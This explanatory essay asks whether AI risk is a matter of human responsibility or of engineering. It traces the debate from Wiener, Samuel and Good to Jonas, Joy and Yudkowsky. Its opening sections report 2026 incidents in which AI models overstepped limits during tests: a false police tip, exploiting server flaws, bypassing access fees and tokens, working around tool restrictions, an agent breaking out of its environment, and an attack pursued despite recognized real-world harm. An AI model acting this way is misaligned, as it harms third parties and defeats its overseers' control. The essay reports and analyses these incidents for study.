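# AI risk as a question of human responsibility or of engineering

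## What it means to call AI risk a moral or a technical problem

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a wrong answer about a medicine to existential risk, meaning the extinction of humanity or a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. People who warn about these risks disagree about where the danger lies. Many adopt the responsibility framing, attributing the danger to human failings such as corporate greed or a species too immature for the power it is acquiring. Others adopt the technical framing, attributing it to the state of the science. They argue that nobody yet knows how to build a very capable system that reliably does what its makers intend, so such a system would be dangerous even in decent and careful hands. Researchers who work on that problem call their field alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims of its developers or users.

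Whether people call AI risk a moral or a technical problem tends to affect spending, laws and who gets blamed. People who see the problem as moral look for rules, penalties or moral education, while those who see it as technical want to fund research or have developers wait until the research has succeeded. Real events seldom fit clearly into one category, though, and a small incident from the summer of 2026 fits both.

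### A false tip in Philadelphia

Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a homicide tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's message mentioned "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page gave no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip ended up as spam, and no investigator worked on it.

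Anthropic treats this as a problem of model behavior. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms alongside three other kinds of conduct: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The company attributes most of these to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It thinks that in the Philadelphia case the model was only producing example content and did not aim to mislead anyone. If the fault lies in the model, the remedy is to change the model, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's plan to modify its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior".

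In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), by contrast, the police department calls the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". In this account, a company let an automated system act on live public websites. It told the system never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it did not prohibit submitting ordinary forms, and nobody noticed the result for ten weeks. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7 (October 8, by its own account). The failure to report the tip accounts for only those last nine or ten days, and the rest of the delay came from not looking for problems.

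If the fault lies with the company, the remedies concern how it runs its tests and who checks on it. Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who asked for "independent, credible, third-party verification", which the company cannot supply by itself.

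Both accounts are accurate, and Anthropic accepts much of each. Bot Mutiny reports that the company concedes it cannot yet rely on alignment training alone. Still, the Philadelphia case is rather weak evidence for the technical framing, because the model had no explicit instruction against submitting forms, and one more line in the prompt might have prevented the incident.

Other incidents are harder to blame on carelessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The human error was a misconfiguration that connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. With the right configuration, the models could not have reached those systems. But researchers also edited a transcript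 from one of the cases so that it gave stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm. Anthropic judged the conduct in the four cases "misaligned" but narrow in scope, and thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The edited transcript is only one test, but it suggests that correcting the human error would have left a fault in the model.

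Even the failure to look is partly an engineering problem. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident, which was serious. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. A company has a duty to monitor its systems, but at this scale it needs tools to do so, because even a conscientious staff could not read that many transcripts.

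### Frames and technical solutions

The two tellings differ in their framing, a term that Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined in a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. To frame a matter is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A frame can be entirely accurate. "A model sent the police a false tip" and "a company left its model unwatched for ten weeks" are two frames for the same event, and each suggests a different culprit. Grammar can frame an event without the writer intending it. The Straits Times' headline has the model as its subject, and the company's delay first appears in the article's opening sentence. Psychologists have run experiments on how people assign blame in such cases.

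The distinction between moral and technical problems predates the debate about AI. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) began with a judgment by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two scientists who had advised American presidents. They wrote that both sides in the nuclear arms race were gaining military power and losing security, and that this dilemma "has no technical solution". Hardin generalized the idea, defining a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. His simplest example was tic-tac-toe, which no technique can win against an opponent who understands the game perfectly. His own subject was population growth, which he thought required "a fundamental extension in morality".

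In Hardin's terms, people who adopt the responsibility framing hold that AI risk has no technical solution. People who adopt the technical framing hold that virtue alone would not be enough to solve the problem, though they don't promise that engineering can solve it either.

Two thought experiments help show whether someone sees AI risk as a moral or a technical problem. In the first, every developer is honest and careful and every user means well. People who think most of the danger would then disappear hold the responsibility framing, while those who think it wouldn't hold the technical one. In the second, engineers can make any system do exactly what its owner wants. This would greatly relieve someone whose worry is technical but hardly relieve someone whose worry is moral, because a tyrant could use an obedient machine as effectively as a nurse could. Many people would remain worried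 in both cases, and they need both framings.

Hardin's definition classifies remedies, however, and diagnosing a problem does not determine its remedy. Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience. On a common pasture, herders who hold back lose out to those who don't, so he wanted "mutual coercion", restrictions that people agree to impose on themselves. This solution is non-technical, but it does not depend on anyone becoming a better person. Calling AI risk a moral problem therefore leaves open whether the remedy is wiser people or stricter law, and public speakers often shift from one to the other.

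A technical diagnosis can just as easily lead to a political response. Someone who believes that nobody can yet make a very capable system safe may conclude that nobody should build one, and a ban is not a technical solution in Hardin's sense. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the police complained about a company's conduct, and much of the company's answer was engineering: a validation step and software that, when Anthropic tested it, blocked all the cases the company had described.

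People can support precaution whether they see AI risk as a moral or a technical problem. Precaution means limiting or delaying an activity before anyone has proved its harm, because the harm could be grave. A modest example is Anthropic's decision to disconnect all its internal evaluations, although the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Such a step can come from distrust of the model or of the people watching it.

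### Three claims in "humans are responsible"

The responsibility framing is so widespread that it can seem like common sense. After the false tip, the Philadelphia police said in a statement reported by Fortune that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Stosz's call for outside verification also focuses on what companies owe the public. Below its article, The Straits Times pointed readers to another headlined "Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?" In 2026, an encyclical and an essay by the head of an AI company took up the broader theme of human maturity.

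Few people would object to the sentence "humans are responsible for what AI does", partly because it can mean at least three things. A listener can agree to the meaning that is easiest to accept while the speaker relies on the hardest.

Calling AI risk a moral problem may mean that people cause the harm. In a weak sense this is always true, since people build every AI system. People also build bridges, but knowing this does not help prevent another collapse when a bridge falls because no engineer of its day understood metal fatigue. The claim is informative only if it means that malice, haste or neglect explains the harm, and that people could have avoided it with the knowledge they had.

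Calling AI risk a moral problem may mean that certain people are answerable for the harm and must explain it, repair it, pay for it or accept punishment, whoever caused it. It may also mean that people or their institutions lack the maturity, in wisdom and self-restraint, to handle so much power. The claim about maturity concerns no identifiable actor and is by far the hardest to test. Someone can believe that Anthropic had a duty to telephone the Philadelphia police in July without holding any view about humanity's maturity.

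A person or company can be answerable for a harm even when it is doubtful that they caused it. In many American states, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the owner was not careless and the dog had never bitten anyone before. Lawmakers put the cost on the owner because the owner chose to keep the dog and is best placed to restrain it. The Philadelphia case is somewhat similar. No one at Anthropic wrote the tip, wanted it sent or picked the page. One can argue about whether the gap in the instructions was negligence or an oversight that any careful team might commit. It is much harder to argue that Anthropic had nothing to answer for, since it ran the test for its own purposes and was the only party able to stop it. Calling the event an accident doesn't settle the matter either, since people blame Boeing for the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 even though nobody intended them.

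A person can regard AI risk as a technical problem and still demand strict accountability. A company bears more responsibility if it releases a system while aware that engineers do not know how to control it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps disappears once both recognize this. They still disagree about whether better conduct would remove most of the danger, and whether "human immaturity" accurately describes what is missing.

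We ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person could foresee and control what it would do. In a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience weaken this condition, since their behavior may come to depend on things that neither maker nor operator could predict. A responsibility gap arises when, for this reason, no person seems fairly answerable for a harm. For example, a diagnostic program might keep learning after a hospital installs it and begin to miss one rare tumor, although its makers tested it properly and the doctors used it as directed.

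One reply is that whoever chooses to put an unpredictable machine to work takes on the consequences. That seems right for anyone who knew how unpredictable the machine was, but it is less convincing for a doctor who had every reason to trust an approved product. Legislators can also close the gap, as they did with dogs, by settling who pays even when nobody deserves blame. Philadelphia is not a good example of such a gap, because Anthropic had written a list of things the model must not do on strange websites and so had foreseen trouble of roughly this kind.

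### Misuse, misalignment and structure

Researchers who sort AI risks by their source have run into the same questions. They used to divide the risks into accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the usual definitions, in which accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways and misuse risks come from people who use systems for malicious ends.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system that follows instructions, as when a swindler has a chatbot write a thousand personal letters to pensioners. The most discussed source of accidents is misalignment, in which a system pursues something that its developers and users did not intend. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the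 fee. Accidents also include human errors, such as mistakenly connecting a test to the open internet.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves a good deal out. People who think in these terms look mainly at the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong, and so they favor remedies aimed at that step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also look further back and ask whether AI creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition more like a winner-take-all contest. They called this perspective "structural", after the contrast social scientists draw between structure and agency.

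A structural risk is harm that arises from competition or institutions, although no single actor intends it and no system malfunctions. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses nuclear deterrence as an example. If AI helped each side track the other's missile submarines, both might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if every program worked correctly and nobody wanted a war.

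Misuse fits the responsibility framing, since the machine works as directed and the person is at fault. Misalignment fits the technical one. Structural risk fits neither well, because it involves no malfunction for engineers to repair and no wrongdoer to blame. Appeals to individual character are also weak where anyone who heeds them loses to a rival. Those who speak of human responsibility can fairly reply that people made the institutions and can remake them, but this is an argument for Hardin's agreed restrictions and gives little support to the idea that better character would be enough.

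The incidents of 2026 are also hard to classify as moral or technical failures. An OpenAI agent broke out of its environment during a security evaluation and breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, The Straits Times reports. Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, according to Bot Mutiny, and Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper approached it. Because three rival companies had similar trouble within a year, one team's carelessness is not much of an explanation. The companies may share a technical gap or a commercial pressure to test quickly on live systems, but the incidents alone are not enough to tell which.

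## From the atomic bomb to the first warnings about machines, 1945 to 1985

The belief that humanity is too immature for its own inventions is older than computers, but the version heard in debates about AI took shape in the decade after Hiroshima. People were then talking about nuclear weapons, and most of what they said was true of those weapons. In 1960, two computing pioneers argued in *Science* over whether machines that learn pose a different kind of danger.

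### Nuclear giants and ethical infants

General Omar Bradley, Chief of Staff of the US Army, gave his *Armistice Day Address* to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on November 10, 1948. He said that knowledge of science had "clearly outstripped our capacity to control it" and that the world had become one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants" (Bradley, 1948). The Spectator (1948) printed the passage three weeks later and remarked that people had said something like it "perhaps rather often before", though not always with the same authority.

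People usually quote the phrase without the rest of the speech, much of which concerns the Soviet Union. Bradley never names the country but accuses it of obstructing the peace. He wanted enough armed strength to deter an attack and patience in negotiation, and he regretted the failure of an American offer to put the atomic bomb under United Nations control, with worldwide inspection. These practical proposals had little to do with ethical growth. Bradley thought that his own government had behaved well and a rival had not, but by speaking of infancy he presented that complaint about one government as a claim about mankind.

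Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian who taught in Germany, developed the idea at greater length in *Das Ende der Neuzeit* ("The End of the Modern World", 1950) and *Die Macht* ("Power", 1951). He argued that modern people had gained power over nature without gaining power over their own power. They had not been taught to use it well, and they mistook every increase in it for progress. Guardini also thought that somebody must always answer for power, but that people in a large organization may each feel like a small part of a process, so that power is exercised without anyone feeling responsible. His remedy was mainly for people to become better through self-discipline and contemplation, though those who did would still have faced rivals who had not.

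*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the best-known appeal of the period, depends less on character than its closing call to "remember your humanity" suggests. It grew out of a BBC broadcast that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Its eleven signatories, scientists and scholars including Albert Einstein, thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would fail unless war was abolished too. Once a war began, both sides would start making the bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that made them would defeat a side that didn't. The signatories therefore asked governments to give up war, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They still welcomed a ban as a first step because it would reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

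This argument about incentives applies to decent governments as much as to wicked ones. It resembles the arms-race dilemma that Hardin later borrowed from Wiesner and York. Yet the Manifesto ends with an emotional appeal, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", which is its best-remembered line.

The astronomer Carl Sagan described technological immaturity as a stage of life. In an article in *Cosmic Search*, a magazine about the search for life elsewhere, he wrote that a single message from space would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". Part of the reasoning is that the number of technical civilizations in the Galaxy at any moment equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by the average time they last. Sagan estimated that there were about a million. If one appeared every ten years, they would have to last an average of ten million years to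 reach that number. If they usually destroyed themselves within a century, there would be only about ten, and we could hardly expect to hear from any of them. A message would therefore be evidence that some civilizations survive their dangerous inventions, though it might not tell us how.

Sagan's metaphor of adolescence is more hopeful than the arithmetic. Most adolescents grow up, with parents to help them and without anyone having to discover how it is done, but nobody knows whether civilizations usually do. Religious leaders and company heads have since applied both Sagan's phrase and Guardini's account of power to AI.

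People who spoke of maturity were right on the main point about nuclear weapons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima did what its designers wanted. Making it more reliable would have protected nobody, and most of the danger would have disappeared if no leader had ever chosen to use such weapons. The first thought experiment from the previous section, in which everyone is honest and careful, has a fairly clear answer here.

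Some nuclear dangers, however, came from technical errors. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto mentions the Bikini test of March 1954, whose fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The bomb released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. Warning systems also failed. In 1979 a training program running by mistake on American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. In both cases people had a few minutes to question the warning and correctly judged it false. Norbert Wiener had already asked what would happen if a machine worked too fast for people to step in.

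### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on a new kind of antiaircraft gun. That work led him and his colleagues to develop cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, according to Terrell Ward Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. Wiener began writing about the social consequences of cybernetics soon after the war.

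At first Wiener thought the danger of machines came mostly from what people make of them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book for general readers, he argued that machines were helpless by themselves, but that a small group might use them to control everyone else. In a 1952 essay on automatic machinery he called the dangers "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Arthur Samuel (1981), a computer scientist who had by then been Wiener's critic for two decades, quoted that sentence in draft comments. Samuel observed that Wiener could be calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far simpler than brains, which was a forecast about engineering.

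Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay that Wiener drafted for The New York Times in 1949 but that the paper never printed. In it he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". He ended the draft by appealing to human character, writing that we can be humble or "arrogant and die". Since both ideas were already in this draft, his later change was one of emphasis.

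That change is plain in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which Wiener adapted from a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. Wiener rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human correction. His argument has four steps.

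Wiener started with machines that learn. A simple checkers program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and it chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have matched the games it won, and then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the person who had written them. The programmer still chose the factors, but no longer decided how much each one counted.

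In the second step of his argument, Wiener granted that people can probably understand any part of a machine's behavior sooner or later. But they may understand it only long after the machine has finished, when criticism is useless, just as good brakes don't help a driver who notices a wall too late.

Wiener concluded from this that an off switch is not enough. Human control works by feedback, so a person has to know that something is going wrong before acting on it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but the brain no longer receives signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. If a machine handles information faster than its owners can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

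The last step concerns the machine's goal, which Wiener illustrated with stories about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because the broom keeps obeying. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. In both stories the magic grants exactly what the person asked for. Wiener also gave a business example, in which the owner of a bottle factory sets its program to maximize production and goes bankrupt, because the factory fills with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier.

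Wiener therefore advised people who start a machine they cannot interrupt to make sure beforehand that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger he described arises only when the instruction differs from what its author wants and the author cannot step in before the damage is done. If the factory owner can see what is happening and stop the machine, a bad instruction wastes only an afternoon's bottles. The example also shows that the machine need not be especially clever or fast, since the owner's trouble is that the news about sales arrives late.

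Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to push the button. Engineers could not train them on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, so they would have to use a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation to get it. Bradley had worried about the people who decide to use the weapon, but in Wiener's example a mistake in the scoring could cause the disaster even if everyone involved wants peace and survival.

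Any sensible factory owner would set a limit on stock, and that would save this owner. But the limit covers only a case the owner has thought of, and the program may still run the equipment to ruin or make bottles too thin to use. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions in the Philadelphia case had the same weakness. Wiener offered no method for writing complete instructions, but he hardly needed one for the machines of 1960, since a person could usually switch them off.

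Wiener treated the problem as both moral and technical, and the article's title includes both words. He described the relation between people and intelligent machines as "a moral problem" close to that of slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He also doubted that using new powers faster is always better. But he mostly asked people for foresight. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that help from machines would place "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence", so honesty alone would not be enough.

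### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the best-known checkers program of the time. He was one of the programmers who could lose to their own programs, but he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from this. His reply, which he called a refutation, appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960, four months after Wiener's article.

Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and produces only what people have put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel allowed that programs might come to change their own rules, or even that one machine might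 design another, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's reply is partly right. Wiener's comparison with slavery depends on the slave having wishes of his own, as the clever Greek slave who came to dominate his Roman master did before anyone bought him. A machine can be intelligent without any such prior wishes, so Wiener had not shown that intelligence by itself makes a machine disobedient. Samuel was also right to resist the old story, which Wiener took from the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, that machines would come to rule mankind.

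But the bottle factory has no will either, and the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" causes trouble by obeying. Samuel had answered the fear of a machine that turns on its maker, as Frankenstein's monster does, but not the fear of one that does as it is told. Journalists of the time tended to treat the two fears as one. Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) put the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster in the same sentence.

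Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions even helps Wiener, whose argument is about the difference between what a programmer specifies in advance and what the programmer wants. Suppose that a programmer specifies one aim slightly wrong, and the machine correctly derives a hundred smaller aims from it. All hundred come from the programmer in Samuel's sense, but the programmer may want none of them.

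The claim that nothing comes out except what someone put in has a similar weakness. It is true in the sense that the program and its data determine the result, but the programmer may not foresee that result, just as whoever wrote down the rules of chess did not foresee the games they allow. Samuel lost to his own program, so he evidently could not predict its moves. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good called the saying that a computer does only what it is programmed to do a cliché that had "begun to wear thin". His example was a program's short proof that the base angles of a triangle with two equal sides are equal. Schoolbooks often prove this by drawing an extra line, but the program compared the triangle with its own mirror image. Good thought that some of the program's proofs were better than those the programmers would have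 found.

Samuel did not change his mind, and by 1981 he thought that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that computers had done far more good than harm. His case was strong on the record up to that year, because few machines then acted quickly, on their own and beyond anyone's power to interrupt. In one of his drafts he complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel used the responsibility framing to reassure. In his view, the intentions are all human, so there is nothing in the machine to fear. Bradley had found a very similar premise alarming.

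### Good's condition

Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, took the prospect of very intelligent machines more literally than either man. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he predicted that a machine able to design a better one would set off an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how.

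Good gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

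As Gizmodo points out, writers often leave out that last condition when they quote the passage. The condition comes close to being circular, because people who need a machine's advice on how to control it must first be able to trust that advice, and a machine that was not docile could give them a false answer. On a milder reading, engineers might get help controlling a slightly more capable machine from one they can still check, and then repeat the process. This avoids the circularity if each machine is trustworthy enough to help with the next, but that is an empirical question, and Good's generation could not test it.

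In the paper's first sentence, which also tends to be left out, Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He was not sure that it would be a blessing. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested, partly as a joke, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". Still, he thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems that people had created. Someone who thinks people are unwise could therefore conclude either that they should slow down or that they urgently need something wiser than themselves.

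Good expected the machine before the end of the twentieth century, and in 1962 had guessed 1978. His dates were wrong, but his sketch of the design was impressive. He described a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly through reward and punishment and would handle ordinary language well. He treated the politics more casually. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he wrote, the two would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine".

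### Technological fixes, forbidden uses and the duty to fear

Good's hope that a machine would solve human problems resembled a respectable idea in American science policy. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) how far engineers could get around social problems by turning them into technological ones. Changing how millions of people behave is slow and uncertain. A technological fix either removes the problem without changing their attitudes or makes it easier to handle. A lecture version, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), opens with the evidence that impressed Weinberg most, the success of large government research programs in producing reactors, bombs and space radar.

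Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large wars less likely by making them suicidal. Bradley had taken nuclear weapons as proof of moral infancy, but Weinberg, a physicist, recommended them because deterrence works even on morally immature leaders, who only need to fear their enemies. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports Weinberg's view, although the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that luck also helped. Deterrence still needs human judgment, as it did in 1983, when the Soviet warning system reported incoming missiles and Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false.

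A smaller proposal shows what can go wrong with such fixes. In August 1965, six days of riots followed an act of police brutality in Watts, a Black section of Los Angeles. According to Technology and Society's review of the book *Techno-Fixers*, Weinberg wrote to the president's science adviser that riots usually happened in hot weather, and suggested air conditioners for people in the slums. The heat may have mattered, but Weinberg treated the one cause an engineer could remove as the cause that counted, and left out the police. In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), the historian Sean Johnston writes that Weinberg hinted that engineers might eventually replace social scientists, and perhaps even lawmakers and religious leaders, as society's problem-solvers. But Weinberg admitted that fixes tend to be incomplete and to create new problems, and he concluded that their main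 use was to buy time for slower social change.

That modest version is hard to dismiss, since seat belts, for example, save careless drivers without making them careful. Two years later Hardin gave the definition of a technical solution described in the previous section. It covers nearly the same remedies, but he used it to show their limits.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. He had earlier written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements back into questions. People confided in it although it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. Among the things computers ought not to do, Weizenbaum included therapy and other tasks that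 call for respect, understanding and love between people. He also warned against projects whose side effects are irreversible and hard to foresee.

A better program would not answer the first of these objections, because Weizenbaum thought the substitution itself wrong, but more knowledge could remove the second. He also worried about large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, though organizations continued to act on their results. Here he drew on Wiener's warning that understanding may come too late, but he blamed the people who chose to keep using systems they could not explain.

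John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered Weizenbaum in a hostile review, arguing that vehement and vague moral condemnation invites abuse by authorities. He had a point about therapy. A lonely patient with no therapist might reasonably prefer a program that helps, and Weizenbaum's disgust is a weak argument against it. McCarthy's complaint is weaker against Weizenbaum's other reason for holding back, which is that nobody can undo a mistake.

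Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, built an ethics on that reason. He hardly discussed intelligent machines in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), which appeared in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984. His examples came mostly from the environment, medicine and genetics. He argued that earlier moral philosophers could assume an act affects only people nearby and within a few years, but that modern technology affects distant generations, and our ability to predict its effects always lags behind our ability to cause them. For Jonas, this gap itself created a duty to find out what we are doing and to restrain ourselves in the meantime.

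Jonas used "responsibility" in an unusual sense, to mean a duty toward the future rather than legal liability for past harm. His model was a parent's care for an infant, who can claim nothing and give nothing in return. Future people are in the same position. He concluded that when the existence of humanity is at stake, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He reasoned that a person may gamble with his own fortune but nobody has the right to gamble with the whole of humanity, and that a missed improvement can still be made later, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

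The rule is persuasive when one option is clearly the safe one, but it gives little help when disaster is forecast for both. Good had supplied such a case by claiming that humanity might not survive without the machine. Jonas would presumably have asked for much better evidence before accepting such a risk as necessary for survival. But his rule sets no standard for how much evidence a forecast of doom needs before it counts, and anyone with enough imagination can produce one. He was also unsure who could impose the restraint, and critics have faulted him for considering whether an authoritarian government might manage it better than a democracy.

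Jonas's argument about ignorance applies to machines like Wiener's. In his account, people who don't know how to make a machine pursue the right purpose have a reason to wait, not an excuse for building it, and they can recognize that reason before anyone has been hurt.

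## The argument that good intentions are not enough, from 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the magazine *Wired* that April, Bill Joy called for the restraint that Jonas had wanted. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. One escaped organism or machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups might cause such a disaster with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon requires. Intelligent robots, he thought, might exist by 2030.

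Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that companies and governments complied. Scientists would follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even when doing so would hurt them personally. His models were the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that banned them. These were weaker precedents than he made them sound, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Joy did admit that verification would be hard, especially for technologies that companies develop for profit.

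Joy wrote that the new powers would be less troubling "if we had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years", and he turned to the Dalai Lama for an ethic of universal responsibility. He also worried about our ability as designers, because a career spent trying to make software reliable had taught him that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He took this as a reason for humility but did not ask what a designer would have to know to succeed.

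The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, answered that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He considered the technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two men disagreed about whether people could stop developing the technologies, but both expected safety to come from better conduct.

### Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In it he described two ways in which people who sincerely want to build an AI that benefits humanity could fail. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if they succeeded. In a technical failure, they try to build the right thing, but it doesn't work as they expect because they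 have misunderstood their own design.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure was communism. Many of its early supporters were honest and intelligent people who could not yet see how it would turn out in the Soviet Union. If they had built a powerful machine to establish communism, it might have kept doing so after everyone could see the results. He thought technical knowledge would help here too. Someone who writes a chess program specifies what counts as winning and lets the program search for moves, because a program that relied on a list of the programmer's good moves would play no better than the programmer. A developer who understood this would try to specify the good that a political system was supposed to bring about, rather than program in the system itself, which is only a means.

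Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who wanted machines to love people. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognize happiness in faces, voices and gestures, then using its judgments as the reward for a more powerful system. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries various actions and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Yudkowsky objected that the recognizer might rate tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces as happier than any living person, and that a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

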